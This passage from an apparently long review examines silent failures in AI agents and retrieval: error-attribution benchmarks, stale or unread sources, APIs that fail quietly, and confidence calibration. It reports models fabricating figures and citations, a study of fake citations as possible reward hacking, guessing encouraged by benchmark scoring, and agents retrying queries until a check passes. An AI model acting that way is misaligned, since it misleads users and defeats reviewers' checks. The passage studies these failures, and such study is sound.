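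Other benchmarks show a similar decline with length. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could find the earliest error responsible for a failure. The best score was 52.5% on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 17.4% on coding runs averaging 120. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 shorter runs, in which people labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, with 89.1% agreement. The best of 20 models located the first error correctly in 65.8% of runs. That score is not directly comparable with the others, because it also gives credit for recognising a run that contains no error. *AgentProcessBench* examined two models' errors in detail and found that both tended to call steps correct, which is a harmful bias when the aim is to catch silent failures.

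Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, for the job. It has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the frontier judges. Another model wrote explanations of the human labels, and Scout first learned to imitate them. It then wrote its own analyses and earned a reward when they matched the labels. The design of the reward matters because most steps are correct, so a model can look accurate by approving everything. Let *R*<sub>c</sub> be the share of correct steps that Scout approves and *R*<sub>i</sub> the share of wrong steps that it flags. For a failed run the reward was

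0.7 × *R*<sub>c</sub> × *R*<sub>i</sub> + 0.3 if the verdict on the whole run was right.

A model that approves every step has *R*<sub>c</sub> = 1 and *R*<sub>i</sub> = 0, so the product of the two gives it a score of 0, rather than the 0.5 it would get from an average.

Scout located first mistakes better than the frontier judges, and it also helped choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the attempt that Scout rated highest raised success from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. The gains were smaller on software repair (75.6% to 78.0%) and on science tasks, which Scout had never seen in training (50.1% to 53.2%). Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the largest gain amounts to seven or eight of them. Choosing also requires at least one good attempt, and five attempts at the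 water-damage claim with the same search tool would all rely on the old policy.

Trained judges need a further check because they can learn shortcuts. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied a benchmark with artificially inserted errors. In one part of it, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error. Judges trained on labels from that part scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. Judges could also rely on an error's usual position. On a set of retail tasks in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step was right 96% of the time. Xu and Gao did not test Scout. Both shortcuts are less likely with TRAVERSE, because its mistakes arose naturally and occur at widely varying points. Scout's gain on unfamiliar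 science tasks is also some evidence that it learned more than a quirk of its training data.

### Failures with no turning point

The annotators found no first mistake in 588 of the 1,371 failed runs, or about 43%. The share was 50% in software, 43% in computer use and 28% in science. Rahman and colleagues attribute these failures to a gradual build-up of weak decisions and exclude them from the figures on recovery and noticing. Their argument that one early mistake usually decides a long run therefore applies only to the other 57% or so of failures, and a tool that locates the first mistake could help only with those.

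The first error in a failed run may not be the one that caused the failure, so someone who stops there could easily blame the wrong step. In 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and one error in each run made it fail. Agents later repaired 62% of the others. About 7% were never repaired but did no harm, as when an agent counted four search results as two and then never used the count.

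Fan and colleagues also argue that failure comes from accumulated mistakes rather than a single wrong action. In their failed runs, between 32% and 65% of the steps were wrong, depending on the benchmark. But once a step was wrong, their annotators marked every later step that depended on it as wrong too, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. One early mistake can therefore count as many wrong steps, so the high percentages are compatible with either explanation.

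## Experiments with wrong, outdated and unread sources

Annotators who judge each step by the evidence the agent had will miss errors in that evidence. Researchers can catch these errors in retrieval experiments because they know which source is right and can check whether the model found, read and used it.

### From query to citation

A retrieval system turns a question into a query, searches a collection, ranks the results and selects some passages. A model then reads them and writes an answer, often with citations. An error at any stage can produce an answer that looks normal. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors of one such system into 16 types, and several of the examples below come from it.

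A query can use a word that the database doesn't recognise. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial directory for senior staff at companies of a given size. The term "vp" returned 28,417 people, but "vice_president" returned none, with no error message. An agent using the second term could easily report that no such people exist.

The search can miss a passage because of how the system split the documents. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, Leung and colleagues' system cited the country's location, climate and topography. It missed the specific reason, which is that the Philippines faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form. The passage with that reason referred only to "the country", so the search rated it as irrelevant.

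A passage can also rank too low to reach the model. When the same system had to compare two defendants' sentences, it named the one who got four years. The passage showing that the other got eight had fallen below the cut-off. Like the software fix that ranked 420th, a drug recall notice can rank below the approval it cancels, according to *Controlling Authority Retrieval*. A search can also mix up near-identical versions of a document. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a question about one version of the Node.js software returned passages from three versions, which disagreed about whether a function was stable. Keeping track of versions during the search raised accuracy on one test from 58% to 90%, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

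Errors can arise when the selection step lets irrelevant passages through. Leung and colleagues' system generated the claim that a company's shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange because unrelated passages mentioned New York, although the documents did not name an exchange.

The model can misread a passage even when it has the right one. In one case the system correctly named the company that had reduced its debts more, but gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million because it added two figures that did not belong together. It also claimed that a company had raised no money in December 2018, although the passages didn't mention fundraising.

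Finally, a citation can point to a real page that does not support the sentence. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. An AI judge found that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source and 27.1% used an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 misrepresented the source in 42.3% of its citations and used an unsuitable source in 8.0%, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 12.3% and 30.1%.

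Most of the errors in Leung and colleagues' system began before the writing stage. Human annotators traced only 93 of 377 errors to that stage. In a larger set of 832 errors, an automatic classifier labelled 229 as missed passages, 178 as misreadings and 34 as fabricated content. Those counts are rough, since the classifier agreed with people about which stage caused an error only 57.8% of the time.

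### Outdated documents and correct memories

In the water-damage claim, the assistant had no other information about the policy. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tested whether an outdated document can also mislead a model that can already answer correctly without it. The test set contains 317 real changes in medicine, law, software and platform policy. After receiving one outdated document, Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 30% of the medical questions it had answered correctly without documents, and Qwen2.5-7B to 37%. These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, switched away from 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

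Putting dates on documents helped little. For 50 of the changes, the researchers showed models the same old document twice, once with the current date given as before the change and once with it given as after. A model that used the dates properly would switch its answer. Qwen2.5-72B did so for 6 of the 50 and Llama-3.1-70B for 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched for all 50 and Llama for at least 47.

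So a publication date on the insurer's old policy would probably not have prevented the refusal, but an end date might have. Someone would have to add it whenever a new policy came out, and the insurer's staff had already forgotten to remove the old one.

### The right page, unopened

Models can also fail to use a current page that their search has found. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among their models. The facts included sports transfers, company results, deaths and drug labels. In one task, the model judged either a current claim, such as "Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid", or a false version of it, which in this case named his former club, Manchester City. Using both versions shows whether a model agrees with any claim it is given.

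The researchers first tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its ordinary web search. They then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models the same ten saved search results for each fact, a setup they call frozen retrieval. The correct page was always among the ten, and the models could open it.

Many answers relied only on snippets, the short extracts that appear with search results. With the saved results, gpt-oss-120b opened no page in 2.6% of its searches, and Qwen3-8B opened none in 76.0%. Luna opened none in 9.9% of its searches with the saved results and 53.6% with its own search. In one case, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had received 18 results, opened none and cited an old article on PayPal's website.

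With the saved results, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those citing a page the model had opened. Across all searches, including those where the model opened a page but did not cite it, the models gave 112 outdated answers out of 2,988 (3.7%), although the current page was available every time.

Subjects varied widely around that average. On sports transfers, the open-weight models' snippet-only answers were out of date 20.2% of the time. The snippets contained the new club for 72% of these facts and the old club for 70%, so they often contained both. For quarterly results and other financial facts, the snippets contained the current value 90% of the time, so opening a page was less necessary.

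Qwen3-8B was the least accurate model and also skipped the most pages, so the comparison does not prove that skipping pages caused the errors. A second experiment gives better evidence. Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of 50 false sports claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. With the page in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b went from accepting 11 of 47 claims to 1 of 50, and Qwen3-8B from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. Putting the page in the prompt also removed the competing snippets, which may explain part of the improvement.

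Even after reading a page, some models failed to find the one outdated line in a list of otherwise true facts. Repeating the question after each page fixed 41 of 157 failures on this task, which suggests that models sometimes lose track of what they are checking.

### Opening the citation

Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer. On the task with one outdated line, 7 of 485 citations (1.4%) were unfaithful when the model found the line, compared with 53 of 91 (58%) when it missed the line or approved the whole list.

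Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a correct answer will rarely contradict a current page. The result is still useful to readers, because a wrong answer often cites a page that contradicts it. The model failed in 91 of these 576 cases, or about 16%. A reader who opened every citation and rejected the answers that the page contradicted would discard 60 answers, 53 of them wrong. The remaining 516 answers would include 38 wrong ones, or about 7%. Checking answers against their citations would therefore cut the error rate by roughly half, while only seeing that a citation exists would not reduce it.

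The 38 wrong answers would remain because the cited page did not contradict them. An outdated page can agree with an outdated claim, as the old PayPal article did. The benefit also varies by model. The cited page contradicted Gemma-4-31B in 16 of its 17 failures with reasoning switched on, but contradicted Luna in none of 12.

Unfaithful citations were much rarer here, at 1.0% to 9.4% of graded answers, than the 30.6% that Seo and colleagues found. The figures are not directly comparable, because Seo and colleagues also counted claims that were missing from the source, and their questions asked for expert advice, which leads to longer answers than a question about a footballer's club.

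### Interfaces that answer a different question

When an agent queries a database through an API, there may be no page to open. Dip and colleagues sent test queries to 15 public research APIs and found three kinds of silent fault:

- Ten APIs ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, which is 691 times too many.
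- Three ignored a filter if its value contained a typing error, such as a bad date.
- Six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned fewer records per page than the query asked for, without mentioning it.

Altogether, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

The researchers' program, SilentGuard, checks for such faults using invariants, which are relationships that any correct API must satisfy. For example, the counts for "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to the count for A. The table shows which faults this rule would catch in a catalogue of 400 records, of which 120 meet A, 100 meet B and 40 meet both.

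| Fault in the catalogue | A and B | A and not B | Sum | A alone | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 120 | 120 | No |
| Every count is one too high | 41 | 81 | 122 | 121 | Yes |
| It treats "and" as "or" | 180 | 340 | 520 | 120 | Yes |
| It never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| It ignores "not" | 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 | Yes, although 40 is correct |
| It also counts near matches for B | 50 | 70 | 120 | 120 | No |

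The check can detect an error of a single record, even though nobody knows the true count. It misses the last fault because the catalogue uses the same wrong definition of B every time. The fifth row shows a false alarm caused by the extra query.

### Why warnings failed

A failed check only helps if the agent acts on it. Across the seven open-weight models that Dip and colleagues tested, the warning reduced the share of wrong answers only slightly, from 74.0% to 70.1%. The agents had registered the problem. In runs with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem. *Stale-Document Poisoning* similarly reports that models sometimes labelled a document as superseded and followed it anyway.

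Dip and colleagues conclude that agents give a number by default. The task required a count, and the warning gave agents reason to doubt the only one available but no other way to finish. When agents were allowed to answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18.2%. The option did not help them find the right count, as correct answers also fell, from 14.1% to 5.0%, while "cannot be determined" rose from 15.9% to 76.8%. Accuracy on fault-free tasks dropped slightly, from 86.3% to 83.5%.

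Permission to abstain also worked unevenly on newer models. With that permission and a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 2.3% of faulty runs and Luna in 45.1%. The most reliable method, SilentGuard, takes the decision away from the model. It removes the failed count from the reply and rejects any final answer that has not passed the check. With SilentGuard, the seven open-weight models were wrong 1.7% of the time. When the researchers left the failed count visible but still rejected it as an answer, the models were wrong 8.8% of the time, partly because agents kept trying new queries until one passed.

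SilentGuard was much weaker on six kinds of fault the researchers wrote after finishing it. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining ones came from faults its check could not detect.

An ordinary error message can help an agent more than a warning, because the agent can learn from it how to recover. In a test on nine real APIs, agents were given documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a safeguard, they answered correctly only 3.5% of the time. When a program checked each query against the API's published list of filters and rejected unknown names, 70.8% of the answers were correct.

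Li and colleagues found the same advantage in commercial services. None of 111 bad queries failed silently when a service published its rules in a form that software could check, compared with 44 of 61 when the rules appeared only in descriptive text. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services, and the platform's own checks produced nearly all of the explicit errors. In their agent tests, 94 runs ended with an empty result. In 41% of these, the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Eleven agents tried another search term, but none recovered.

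### What differs inside the model

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how Llama-3 8B processed retrieved text when it answered correctly and when it answered incorrectly, using 500 answers of each kind for each of three question sets. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each piece of text influences others as the model produces its answer.

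Influence passed through longer chains and spread over more of the text in correct answers than in incorrect ones, where the chains were more broken and a few words carried most of the influence. When the retrieved passages mixed useful and distracting material, the model also processed the question itself more in the early layers for correct answers. For incorrect answers, it moved sooner to passages that resembled the question on the surface.

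These differences could result from harder questions. To test whether they contribute to errors, Guo and colleagues strengthened the model's attention to the question and weakened its early attention to the retrieved text. Accuracy on 667 questions with mixed passages rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This is some evidence that the pattern contributes to errors, but the gain is modest and comes from one small model.

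Walters and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem when they gave models a note naming a footballer's old club, followed by a page naming the new one. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club led in some of the later layers, but the old club overtook it just before the answer, so the page had influenced the model without changing its answer. Both texts were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show memory winning over retrieval. In the tests with medical documents, models followed current documents almost every time and often followed outdated ones too. Together, these results don't support a simple rule that models trust retrieved text too much or too little.

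### Fewer inventions, better-hidden errors

The case for retrieval is strong. In Walters and colleagues' experiment, search raised accuracy on the claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, models corrected at least 97% of their wrong medical answers when given current documents. Fabrication made up a small share of the errors that Leung and colleagues counted, although they did not test the same model without retrieval.

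Retrieval also leaves a source to check, but the record is often incomplete. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots took some claims in their answers from search results they didn't cite. More searching may not help. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that deeper searches made citations less accurate, while surface measures of citation quality stayed about the same.

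The remaining errors take more work to find. A lawyer can expose an invented court case by searching for it and finding nothing, but an outdated or misread source exists, and its link works. The reader has to open the page and compare it with the answer to catch a misreading, and also has to know what replaced the source to catch an outdated one. If the insurer's assistant had cited the policy, the customer could have opened the link and found a genuine clause with a 30-day limit.

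## Measurements of whether confidence tracks correctness

The insurer's staff never opened that link either, because the assistant had given its refusal a confidence of 96% and they review only decisions below 90%. Their rule works if wrong decisions tend to get lower scores than right ones. In tests of language models, wrong answers often do get lower scores, but the gap varies widely with the model, the task and the kind of score.

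### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system falls short of this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*n*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − accuracy in bin *b*|,

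where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in the bin and *n* the total. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of 0. The result depends partly on where the bins begin and end.

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all answers, where *p* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't require grouping answers into bins, and lower scores are better. Confident errors raise the score most. A wrong answer at 96% confidence adds 0.92 to the sum, while one at 50% adds 0.25.

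Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose two assistants each make 1,000 decisions and get 900 right. Assistant A reports 90% confidence in every decision. Assistant B reports 98% confidence in 800 decisions, of which 784 are right, and 58% confidence in the other 200, of which 116 are right.

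| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's scores don't help a reviewer decide which files to open first. With B, a reviewer who opens the 200 files with lower confidence scores will see 84 of the 100 errors.

A system can also be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about every case in a particular group. Suppose the insurer's assistant reports 96% confidence in each of 1,000 decisions, and 960 of them are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated even if the 40 errors come from wrongly refusing every claim reported between day 31 and day 60.

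### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to state one. This works with any model, but the stated score is itself generated text, and the wording of the request can affect it.

A second kind of score uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a program can read the probability of each option letter. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities. The probabilities are also less informative for models that reason before answering, because much of the uncertainty lies in the reasoning, and the final letter may be nearly certain by the time the model writes it.

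The third measure of confidence is how often a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version on 4,326 factual questions. A model wrote two independent answers, judged whether they were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The reported scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell less, from 30% to 20%.

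Agreement among a model's repeated answers cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) looked for signs that confident errors are fragile. Okutomi gave three small open-weight models questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered with high confidence, some correctly and some incorrectly, and added slight random disturbances to the input. The models' internal states changed by about the same amount on both sets of questions. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4.1 mini made the errors, but the test was run on other models.

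In the water-damage claim, all three scores would probably be high. The old clause supports a refusal, so the model is likely to give the word "decline" a high probability, and a second run would retrieve the same clause.

### Why models guess

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a language model is prone to stating falsehoods even when its training data is ideal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that can answer "I don't know" and explains why later training fails to remove the problem.

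The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is small. If the training data never mentions the birthday, the model can sort true from false dates no better than a coin toss. The sorting error rate is then close to one half, and the bound on the error rate is close to 100%.

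The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Calibration in this proof refers to the probabilities the model assigns to whole responses, so a model could still write a date and add that it is probably wrong. The result also does not apply to a model that always abstains.

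Developers then train the model further and choose between versions partly by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On the same factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had a slightly higher accuracy score than GPT-5-mini. However, more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

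A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining costs nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The insurer's 90% rule therefore makes sense if a wrong decision costs nine times as much as a right one gains, provided the scores are accurate.

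Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. When they tested this on four frontier models, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty did not make the models' estimates of how likely they were to be wrong accurate.

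Other researchers dispute how much incentives explain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination follows from the transformer, the architecture of most current language models, and that incentives affect only its surface form. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two views, arguing that built-in limits guarantee some errors and that grading that gives no credit for uncertainty adds more. The dispute is partly about what counts as solving the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% but calls hallucination avoidable because a model can abstain. That is true, but a model can abstain selectively only if it has some internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

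An experiment on fabricated citations partly supports the incentive account. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open-weight models at different stages of training on 900 questions. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before the later training stages to 56.7% after them, and asking for citations sharply increased it in the fully trained models. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to cite sources. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do.

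*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that prompts alone could change the number of confident wrong answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Praising caution reduced the number, and praising competence increased it.

### Stated confidence in tests

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was right.

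On questions with four options, a system that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence each time has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 although it answered 55% of the questions correctly, because it was often confident when it was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

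Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score, but the score, where lower is better, rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates. A model with accuracy *a* that reported *a* for every answer would score *a*(1 − *a*). That is 0.143 for Gemini, which was right 82.7% of the time, and 0.182 for Claude, which was right 76.0% of the time. Since the two tied, Claude's confidence added more information beyond its average accuracy. Flash-Lite would have scored 0.247 by reporting 55% every time, far better than it did.

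Difficulty also affects calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but the models were underconfident on easy sets and overconfident on hard ones. People show the same pattern, which arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. In one set, LifeEval, the models estimated the age at which a person would die and the chance that the estimate was within a given number of years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. For estimates within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. An insurer that checks calibration on routine claims may therefore get too favourable a picture of the difficult ones.

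The legal test in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) is closer to the water-damage claim, because the right source was missing from some questions. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion and five candidate holdings (statements of what an earlier case decided), and the model had to pick the one the court had cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

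The main test did not collect confidence ratings from these models, but a pilot with 1,000 questions did. When none of the options was correct, GPT-6 Luna still picked a holding 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 in those wrong picks. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 on the same questions for two decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The pilot covers only one language model and one legal task, but it shows that a model can be highly confident in a plausible substitute when the right document is absent.

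A much smaller study shows that comparing confidence scores between models can be misleading. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to its author's age and sex. In the basic version of the task, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. A rule that accepted answers above 80% confidence would have favoured the worse model. Within five of the six models, answers given with higher confidence were not right more often. Lee chose the three texts because they defy stereotypes, so the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

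### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about the second stage. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

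In four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. Token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Across all the tests, including four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the model's own later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

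A gap of this kind can arise without any special link to commitment. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some level, confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly, regardless of how well it predicts correctness. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). This supports Kumaran's view that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit, separate from the evidence for the answer. The test uses token probabilities to approximate that evidence, and the approximation is worse for reasoning models.

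In every combination of model and question set, models still abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The difference ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points for non-reasoning models and from 5 to 26 for reasoning models.

Even the larger differences leave many errors. Suppose a model is right half the time and abstains after 30% of its right answers and 52% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 35 right ones and 24 wrong ones remain, so accuracy rises only from 50% to 59%.

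Stronger instructions to abstain remove more errors but also more correct answers. When Okutomi made GPT-4.1 mini answer all 532 yes-or-no questions in a set, 21.1% of the answers were wrong with a confidence of at least 80%. When the model could abstain on questions too vague to answer responsibly, that share fell to 2.8%, but the model answered only 43% of the questions. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 64% to 32%. Models allowed to abstain after a failed tool check showed a similar trade-off.

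### Whether more reasoning helps

Studies disagree on whether extra reasoning makes confidence more accurate. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of adults in a country with diabetes. Each estimate came with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Across all models and levels of reasoning effort, the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time.

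| Study | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | GPT-5 at low, standard and high effort | Multiple choice | Brier scores of 0.141, 0.117 and 0.121 |
| Michael and colleagues | Five reasoning models and six chat models | Age at death | ECEs of 0.037 and 0.150 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Nine models at up to three effort levels | Ranges for statistics | No consistent change with effort |
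| Kumaran | Four reasoning and four non-reasoning models | Several question sets | Similar gap between predicting commitment and correctness |

Hobor and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lacombe and colleagues, in which larger reasoning budgets made calibration worse because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high.

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Michael and colleagues compared different models, which differ in much more than reasoning. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran a better test by varying the reasoning effort of a single model. GPT-5's ECE fell only from 0.078 at low effort to 0.067 at standard effort, well within the variation between runs, and high effort gave no further improvement. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, some models answered fewer and easier questions at low effort, which made low effort look better than it was.

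The measures also differ. The Brier score can improve because a model gets more answers right or its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, even if its ECE hardly changes. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, models gave wider ranges at higher effort, but the ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often.

Differences between the tasks may explain more. In LifeEval, a model can work out its confidence from the information it has, since a guess is more likely to be within 20 years than within one. A model that does not know a country's diabetes rate cannot find it by reasoning for longer, and the extra text may only add reasons to believe a bad estimate. This would account for most of the results, but none of these studies varied task, model and measure together.

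### What a review threshold can repair

Suppose a third assistant, C, sorts its decisions exactly as B does but inflates the scores. It gives 99% to the 800 decisions that B scored at 98%, and 95% to the 200 that B scored at 58%. The insurer's staff review every decision below the threshold.

| Assistant and threshold | Decisions reviewed | Errors among them | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
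| A, 90% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, 90% | 200 | 84 | 16 |
| C, 90% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, 97% | 200 | 84 | 16 |

The 90% rule catches none of C's errors, but a higher threshold would catch most of them. To find it, the insurer needs a sample of checked decisions. In a random sample of 500, staff would expect about 100 decisions at 95%, of which 42 are wrong, and about 400 at 99%, of which 8 are wrong. They would learn that C's decisions at 95% have only a 58% chance of being right, and could raise the threshold to 97%. This would still miss 16 errors in the full 1,000 decisions, because they have the same score as 784 right decisions and no threshold can separate them. With A, any threshold sends staff either every decision or none.

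Demir's pilot follows the same pattern. Making GPT-6 Luna abstain when its confidence was below 0.90 substantially reduced its wrong picks, even though its confidence in those picks averaged 0.91. But 0.90 has no special meaning, and Demir notes that finding such a threshold requires labelled data.

A second model can provide a check that does not depend on stated confidence. In Demir's main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model chose the same one, that fell to 9.4%. The share of questions sent to a person although the correct holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on *k*, the cost of a wrong citation relative to an unnecessary review. Per 100 questions, the total cost is

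*k* × (wrong citations) + (unnecessary reviews).

With *k* = 1, the totals are 21.4 for Gemini alone and 22.1 for the pair, so adding the second model doesn't help. With *k* = 5, the totals are 95.0 for Gemini alone and 59.7 for the pair. Demir knows of no measured value of *k* for legal research.

Labelled data can also correct ranges that are too narrow. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of their questions to measure how far the true value lay from each estimate, as a multiple of the width of the model's range. They then widened the ranges for the other 70% by the multiple that would have covered the true value for about 95% of the first group. In most cases, close to 95% of the new ranges contained the true value. The method did not improve the estimates themselves, and it works only on average and only if new questions resemble the labelled ones.

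A change of policy breaks that condition. If the insurer fitted its threshold to decisions made before the change, a refusal at 45 days was correct when staff labelled it. If staff instead used the current policy to label a random sample of 500 of the 1,000 later decisions scored at 96%, they would find about 20 of the 40 wrong refusals. No threshold could separate those refusals from the 960 right decisions with the same score, but staff would be able to trace the errors they found to the outdated document.

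## Tests of whether software checks, AI judges and people notice

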